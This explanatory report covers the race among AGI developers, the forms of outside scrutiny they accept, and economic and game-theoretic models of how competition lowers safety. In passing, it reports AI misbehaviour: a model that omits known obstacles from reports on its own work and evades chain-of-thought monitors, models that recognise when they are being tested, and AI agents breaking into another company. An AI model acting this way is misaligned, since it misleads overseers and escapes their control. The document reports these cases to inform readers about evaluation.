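# Competition among AGI developers and their willingness to accept outside scrutiny

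## Who is racing to build AGI, and what counts as outside scrutiny?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at their level or better. A few companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, mostly in private. Governments, researchers and the public know only what the companies publish about this work or let outsiders examine. Competition between the companies affects how much they let outsiders examine.

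There is no agreed test for AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a narrower definition than the one above: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. The essay considers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" AGI by this definition, because the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, got a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

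A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A developer is in a race when its reward depends on finishing before its rivals, so time spent on anything else, including safety testing and answering outsiders' questions, sets it back. A developer can be in a race without wanting to be. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international framework for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories gave "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone.

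### The competitors

The main American competitors are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The leading Chinese laboratories include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run.

Epoch AI compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets one older model at 130 and another at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress at the frontier.

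| Developer | Model | ECI score | Date of Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | October 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | August 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153 | August 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 153 | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151 | August 2026 |
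| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 150 | August 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149 | August 2026 |

The leading models' scores are close. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. By November 17, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong describes these two models as the top pair on the index. Google's 166 somewhat understates its position. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that score for Gemini 4 Argon in an earlier *Epoch Brief*, and Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, for which Epoch has not published a score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Carbon at 60 on a separate index, just behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on that index.

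Even small gaps on the ECI are informative. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both score 169, and Epoch gives Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 166. The ranking on a given day is therefore fairly reliable, but it doesn't last. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for even a third as long. Globaia counts 12 times that the record passed from one company to another.

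The scores in the lower rows of the table are old, and Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all released newer models since, so it is fairer to compare them with the best score in the same August data, which was 161. On that basis, Meta was about six months behind the leaders, Alibaba and Z.ai about seven, and xAI ten or eleven. The conversion from points to months is rough. Epoch AI measured the delay directly and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed ones by 8 points on average since January 2026, and by four months. At the trend rate, a gap of 8 points would suggest a delay of seven months.

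How far behind the Chinese laboratories are is a matter of dispute, and the answer depends a good deal on the measure.

- Inc. Russia reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026.
- Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models in July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
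- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at just 3% in October, as The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) relates.

The 3% figure is an outlier and probably the least informative. It comes from a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Models within a few points of each other near the top of one test can still differ greatly on harder work. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, noted that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2.

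Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, who quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough, since nobody she asked in Washington could name a sufficient one.

### The evaluators

Outside scrutiny means examination of a developer's models, records or practices by people it does not employ. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or assesses a developer's safety practices. There are only a few dozen in the world, by an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The ones that come up most often are these:

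- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
- Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who are supposed to control them.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, builds tools for inspecting how models behave.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
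- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the US government. It began inside NIST, and thezvi, in *AI #190*, listed its move to the White House among the news of October 2026.
- The AI Security Institute does the same job for the British government. Washington restored its early look at American models that same month, according to a headline that Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold*, carried.

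### Forms of scrutiny, from the shallowest to the deepest

The shallowest form of scrutiny is reading what a developer publishes, including research papers and the system card, a report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. An outsider can learn a lot from a frank card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi found several unflattering admissions in OpenAI's card for its November models. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But the developer decides what goes into the card, and NPR found that details of how the results came about can be scant. Outsiders who read the card add no risk of leaks, because rivals read it on the day it comes out. By then the developer has already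 weighed the disclosure cost, which is what it loses when information it reveals helps its rivals.

Outsiders can also test a released model. NIST tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Epoch tested GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai. Working without human input, GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Tests like these can establish what a model is able to do without relying on the developer's word. But they happen after release, so anyone could already download GLM-5.3 when Epoch ran its experiment. They also reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and nothing about the models it hasn't released.

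A rival can run the same tests, so again an evaluator has little to leak. The release itself exposes the model, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories have gained a lot this way, though several of them deny it. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and Linford's headline said the company had sealed Claude's reasoning. The change protects Anthropic from copying, but it presumably also leaves an honest outside tester with less to examine.

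An evaluator who tests a model before release may affect the outcome, because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Anthropic had the AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design test Fable 5.2 before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The evaluator learns, with limited certainty, what the model can do and some of the ways it misbehaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that such testing has become harder to do reliably because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed.

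If word of a pre-release test got out, a rival would learn that a new model exists, roughly how strong it is, and when to expect it. Even two weeks' warning is enough for the rival to bring forward an announcement, which matters when the lead can change hands within weeks. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13.

Testing a model can't show whether the company follows its own safety rules, how much of its computing power goes to safety research, or how quickly its unreleased models are improving. To find out, an evaluator has to read internal records and interview staff. METR did so at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews. A leak at this level of access would seriously hurt the company, because a competitor could learn from the records which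 lines of research worked and avoid trying the ones that didn't.

Embedded evaluation goes further by placing evaluators inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators can notice problems they wouldn't have known to request records about, such as a safety check that staff routinely skip when a deadline is close. But they can also learn the company's training methods, research plans, and security weaknesses, which is roughly what a rival would learn by hiring away a senior employee.

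An audit is an independent party's assessment of whether a developer meets a stated standard. NPR reported that no law requires outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. However, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

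A compulsory audit belongs at the far end because the developer can't decline it, or end it when the findings become awkward. It doesn't necessarily reach deeper than embedded evaluation, since its depth depends on what the law requires the auditor to check. An auditor who only reviewed paperwork would see less than Accenture's staff might. The public learns whether the company met the standard. A leak could expose whatever evidence the auditor collected, and because so few organisations are qualified, one auditor might well hold several competitors' secrets at once.

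METR's work at Anthropic shows why deep access is hard for outside reviewers to get. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. Readers can't check this for themselves. By Globaia's account, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Even if Anthropic's reason is sincere, the problem remains that deeper access gives more assurance but also exposes more of what competitors want. It is unclear how much access a developer will accept while it is trying to finish first.

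## Why does it matter so much to be first?

A developer that finishes ahead of its rivals may gain scientific credit, customers and investment. Some people expect the first developer to build AGI to gain lasting power over everyone else. How much the runner-up loses depends heavily on the prize, and so does the pressure to hurry.

Scientific credit goes to the first team to announce a result, even if another finishes the next day, so a team risks losing it with every extra week of checking. AI developers now quarrel over this credit much as scientists do. In September 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that certain equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one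 of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

Customers are more forgiving, because the second-best model still sells, particularly if it costs less. But leads at the frontier are now short. If a developer expects its model to lead for four months, delaying release by a month for more testing uses up a quarter of the time when buyers have most reason to choose it.

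Investors usually reward speed too, though they can also delay an announcement. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, late on November 15, 2026, just before Anthropic's stock market debut. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. Alpöge wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", and he released the proof on November 20, the day after the debut. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it would be false. Anthropic apparently risked losing credit for being first to one of the greatest results in mathematics by waiting several days for the sake of its share sale.

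### Would the first AGI settle the contest?

The argument that an AI race is winner-takes-all starts with AI that can do AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain the reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, although they oppose racing. Each AI helps build a better one, which is better still at building the next, and the same loop may speed up chip design and manufacture. The result could be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise to AI far more capable than people. The first state to get there might be able to dominate the others. Some analysts fear that it could even find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival without a nuclear deterrent.

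On this view, a small lead is enough. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly four months later. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the leader is about five points ahead. If AI made both developers' progress ten times faster, the same four-month gap would equal about 47 points, nearly twice the distance between the highest and lowest scores in the previous section's table. So even if followers catch up within months, being first could still matter, depending mainly on whether the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

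James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that being first matters so much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI won't make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. Nobody can rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender has cheap countermeasures, including decoys, random movements and computers kept off any network. Even a state with an enormous economic and military advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues list other arguments made by sceptics, including that even brilliant designs take time to go through procurement and production, and that spies may pass them to the other side.

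The gaps between companies have been short so far and the leader has changed often, which also favours the sceptics. But nearly all of this evidence comes from years when people did most of the research, so it's weak evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion, even though it's good evidence that no company has a lasting lead today.

The first developer gains power only if it can control what it has built, a further condition that enthusiasts for racing tend to overlook. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the least familiar of the dangers in a race. If it happened, the first developer would lose along with everyone else.

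This prize is uncertain, but belief in it may be enough to start a race. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they think AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even where no race exists, because it can start one. A government that believes it is losing has a reason to spend more and regulate less. Its rival sees the spending, takes it as proof of hostile intent and responds in kind. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

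Such language is common in American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence so far. If they are right, American officials are helping to create the race that Bessent's argument partly rests on.

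The criticism is convincing about governments but less so about companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for the same customers no matter how people in Washington described the competition. Some of the people closest to it dislike it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, doubts that a slower race would be safer. She argues that the dangerous period is the long, ambiguous one before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, but a developer that fears losing has good reason to stay quiet about its progress.

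### What second place costs a scientist

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured the value of being first in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer, so it is unusually clear who was racing whom. Researchers upload their finished structures to a shared repository, the Protein Data Bank, which hides each one until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before a competitor's became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

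The design is strong because both teams had finished before either could see the other's result, so the losing team would presumably have published first if the winner hadn't existed. The order of finish wasn't strictly random, but Hill and Stein found it very hard to predict from the teams' experience or prestige.

Getting "scooped", or beaten to publication, carried a moderate penalty. Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They still received 44% of the pair's combined citations, whereas in a winner-takes-all contest they would have received none. Most of the citation loss came from journal editors' preference for novelty. Once Hill and Stein accounted for where papers appeared, the difference in citations fell to 4%. Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65%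 of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Scientists believe that the penalty is much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists and compared their answers with the records:

| | What scientists expected | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing anyway after getting scooped | 67% | 85% |
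| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The more people fear losing, the more they hurry. If AI developers likewise overestimate what they would lose by coming second, they rush more than the real prize warrants. A famous company might also lose less by coming second than its staff suppose, although researchers who finish second can still publish their paper in a journal, and a product launch has no equivalent.

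A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examines how rushing affects the quality of research. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential (the citations a researcher could have expected before starting) from facts such as the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The Protein Data Bank scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so they didn't have to use fame as a stand-in for quality. Teams on high-potential projects were 60% more likely to be in a race. They finished more than two months sooner, but the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

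Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could also explain the lower quality. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the effect by only about 10%, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared these teams with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded and aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so priority matters much less to them. The quality of their work also fell as potential rose, which suggests that difficulty plays some part, but it fell far less steeply. Subtracting their decline from that of the other teams leaves 0.4 standard deviations as the effect of competition. On the least important proteins, where hardly anyone was racing, the two kinds of team did about equally good work.

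The subtraction is valid only if hidden difficulty increases with potential in the same way for both kinds of team, which nobody can observe directly. But the genomics groups may also care a little about priority, so Hill and Stein consider 0.4 conservative. They also ran an experiment that avoids the problem. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random half that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing. Those scientists planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower overall, but 5% to 10% lower for substantial checks such as repeating the main experiment. More than 8,000 researchers in a range of sciences answered the same questions with broadly similar results. These results agree with the evidence from real races, though what people say they would do in an imagined race is weaker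 evidence than what they did in real ones.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. They contrast it with work that others can extend cheaply, such as a survey of bird proteins that covers only half the species it could have. AI has both kinds of flaw. A developer can often repair a closed model with an update, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

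Hill and Stein name three conditions under which rushing lowers quality: competitors agree on which goals are valuable, coming second is a disadvantage, and quality depends more on steady effort than on sudden insight. The first two clearly hold among AI developers. The third probably holds for safety testing, which is mostly patient work, and holds less well for discovering new training methods.

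Changing the rewards may help. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists who copy whatever research habits succeed. When the first to report a discovery got the reward, the population shifted towards smaller and less reliable studies. Larger rewards for the runner-up and higher start-up costs for each study both weakened this shift. Some journals already give runners-up a grace period during which they will still consider a scooped paper.

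### Two announcements in mathematics

In July 2025, AI developers had to choose between announcing their results early and waiting for outside graders. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students and has six problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave that year's problems to an experimental model. Both models solved the same five and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

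Google had officially entered the IMO. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's own coordinators had graded the model's answers by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI hadn't entered, and it organised the grading itself. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, collected both companies' accounts and quoted OpenAI's original announcement that three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score.

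OpenAI published its result first, on Saturday, July 19, at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, where the contest had just ended. Google followed on Monday, July 21 (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's graders complained that an AI company had announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The post doesn't name the company, but the timing fits OpenAI.

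The companies disagree about what the organisers asked for. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a member of the IMO's board had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the board had wanted every laboratory to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Harmonic, a smaller company that also took part, said the board had asked for silence until July 28, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. These accounts can all be true, since OpenAI was outside the official arrangement and may never have received the longer request. If so, agreeing to outside grading also meant waiting for it before announcing a result.

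Google waited two extra days and received an official grade, but the grade gave little insight into its model. Luong and Lockhart state that the IMO's review didn't cover the system, the process or the underlying model. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation couldn't establish how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explained in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) that this matters because such models often produce many solutions and submit the best, as if a group of students had worked separately and then handed in a single paper. The achievement was real, but less informative than the companies' hurry suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems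 were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, needed no panel of graders. Alpöge, who found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. He released no version for human readers because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. One day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified that the proof was correct.

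Several independently written programs checked the proof's logic. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one took about 28 minutes and another a little over three. But a program can confirm only that the argument establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still had to check that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the code didn't assume what it was supposed to prove. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the proof used Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that checkers also rebuilt the proof on an isolated machine, and that this second copy matched the original byte for byte.

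None of this required Anthropic to explain how Claude had found the proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* observed that Alpöge's note didn't identify the version of Claude. The code contains the whole argument, so rivals can study the mathematics, but they learn nothing from it about the model's training, the computing power it used or the approaches that failed. Anthropic could therefore satisfy its most sceptical critics while revealing almost nothing about how Claude worked. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians most love Lean for letting them work with people they have never met. The same property lets competitors accept each other's results.

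The checkers can't provide an understanding of the proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Alpöge himself admits that parts of it are beyond his expertise.

Theoretical computer scientists have had the same problem on a larger scale. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, but its public list for the 2027 meeting showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee blamed AI for making it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the committee adopted experimental rules that limit each person to five submissions, make submissions public with their authors' names, and require a video for each in which an author explains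 the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The limit and the video make each paper harder to submit, and this kind of change slowed the decline in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues. Publishing the list may have the opposite effect, because a dated public submission is a claim to priority, which gives authors a reason to submit early.

### Why a safety claim is harder to check than a proof

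A theorem is true or false regardless of who proved it or how. Riehl illustrates this with an unexpected letter from a stranger who claims to have a proof. An expert might need hours to study the proof if it is written in ordinary prose. If it is in a form that a computer can check, the expert needs to understand only the statement of the theorem, because the program checks the proof. Finding the proof may take years and a great deal of money, but once it exists, the evidence is complete and anyone can inspect it.

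A claim that an AI model is safe doesn't come with evidence of this kind, partly because there is no agreed statement to check. No library contains an exact definition of a safe model, as Mathlib does for the Riemann hypothesis, and experts disagree about which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. Engineers can sometimes prove a narrow property of software, such as that a program never writes to a certain file, but "This model won't help anyone build a weapon" is much too vague to prove.

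A safety claim also covers every situation that the model might meet, while tests cover only some of them, so no number of good answers can prove the claim, though one bad answer can refute it. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the model might still fail three times in every 1,000 uses. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, but models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

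An outsider who wants better evidence has to ask how the developer trained the model, which tests it failed along the way, what the company changed afterwards and how the model behaves in internal use. Alpöge could convince the world within a day without answering any such questions. If a developer doesn't answer them about safety, outsiders have to take its word, but answering them could show rivals how to catch up.

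## Does a race make developers take less care?

A study found that structural biologists did worse work when they were racing, but it would be hard to repeat with AI developers. There are too few companies to compare, and outsiders can't see how much care each one takes. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models of a race in which safety work takes time, and have paid people to play one as a game. Competition makes disaster more likely in nearly all the models. The modellers disagree about whether rivals are safer when they know more about each other, which matters for outside scrutiny because evaluators produce that kind of knowledge.

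### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later modelling papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a team with weaker technology can still win if it drops enough precautions. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, regardless of how careful the losers were.

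A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one behind by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team has to go just below *s* − *D* to overtake it, and would then receive about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it receives (1 − *e*)*s*. It is indifferent between the two when

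*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader sets its level of care at *D*/*e*, because if it took more care, the other team would gain by overtaking it. If its lead is so large that *D*/*e* exceeds 1, it chooses full safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With the same lead but an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. A dead heat is the worst case, because the winner then takes no precautions.

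The leader causes the disaster here, even though the pressure comes from its rivals. So a developer might cut corners without ever losing its lead, just because a rival is close behind, and the top AI developers are currently very close to each other. But nobody can measure *D* or *e* for a real company. The percentages show how the risk responds to its causes and aren't forecasts.

### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

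Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters relative to caution. If *μ* is 2, a lucky draw can help a team twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team wins one race in *n* anyway, and each of those wins is now slightly more dangerous. Gain and cost balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. The formulas for the three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

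| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing. In the top row, teams that know nothing already take every precaution, so learning that they have a big lead couldn't make them any safer. But learning that a rival is close makes the leader take fewer precautions, so on balance knowledge does harm.

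A race is often less dangerous when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public, because only a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety. That gamble wins only if all the other teams are weak too, which rarely happens when capabilities vary widely. When capabilities are public, teams have a reason to gamble whenever the top two are close. The bottom row shows an exception, where enmity is low and capability counts for little. There, a team that knows only its own weakness may gamble needlessly against an even weaker rival, and publishing both capabilities would lead it to take more care.

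Later work on races between states supports this more mixed view. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that when capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to hurry. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the same work, adds that public knowledge can stop a team from wrongly believing it is behind and starting a dangerous race as a result.

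Information about AI developers' progress is partly public and partly private. Anyone can look up a released model's scores, but only the developer knows what it has in-house. METR's finding that Anthropic had probably sped up made some of that private information public, and a rival that read it might well have decided to hurry.

This is a real argument against publishing some of what evaluators learn, but it covers only what they learn about capabilities. The teams in the model never learn about each other's precautions, so Armstrong and colleagues didn't study information like an evaluator's report about whether a company follows its own safety rules.

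### How the number of competitors changes the risk

Doubling the number of teams halves the care each one takes under the formula *s* = *μ*/(*en*), unless they all started at full safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are known to everyone or to no one. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one that took little care.

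*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, rather than having a fixed ability. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and putting more into safety lowers the chance that its AGI ends in "doom". When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

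They also find a critical number of companies above which all of them keep racing even though a company that reaches AGI can expect a loss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that safe AGI is worth 60 to the winner, every company loses 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 50% chance of causing one whoever builds it. Even the winner expects to lose 20, whereas every company would get 0 if nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while the others race expects to lose 50, and joining with a one-in-four chance of winning reduces that expected loss to 42.5, so it joins.

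Dziuda gave the same reasoning to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three authors work, saying that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race. The authors think this may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while building it as fast as they can. A rule that binds every company would free each of them from having to keep up. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a related conclusion, that the race stops only if developers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability this would take.

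The critical number of companies also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more can also make AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because some of the extra goes to safety. When there are more companies than that, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

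Gan (2026) quantified a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research to when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
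| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

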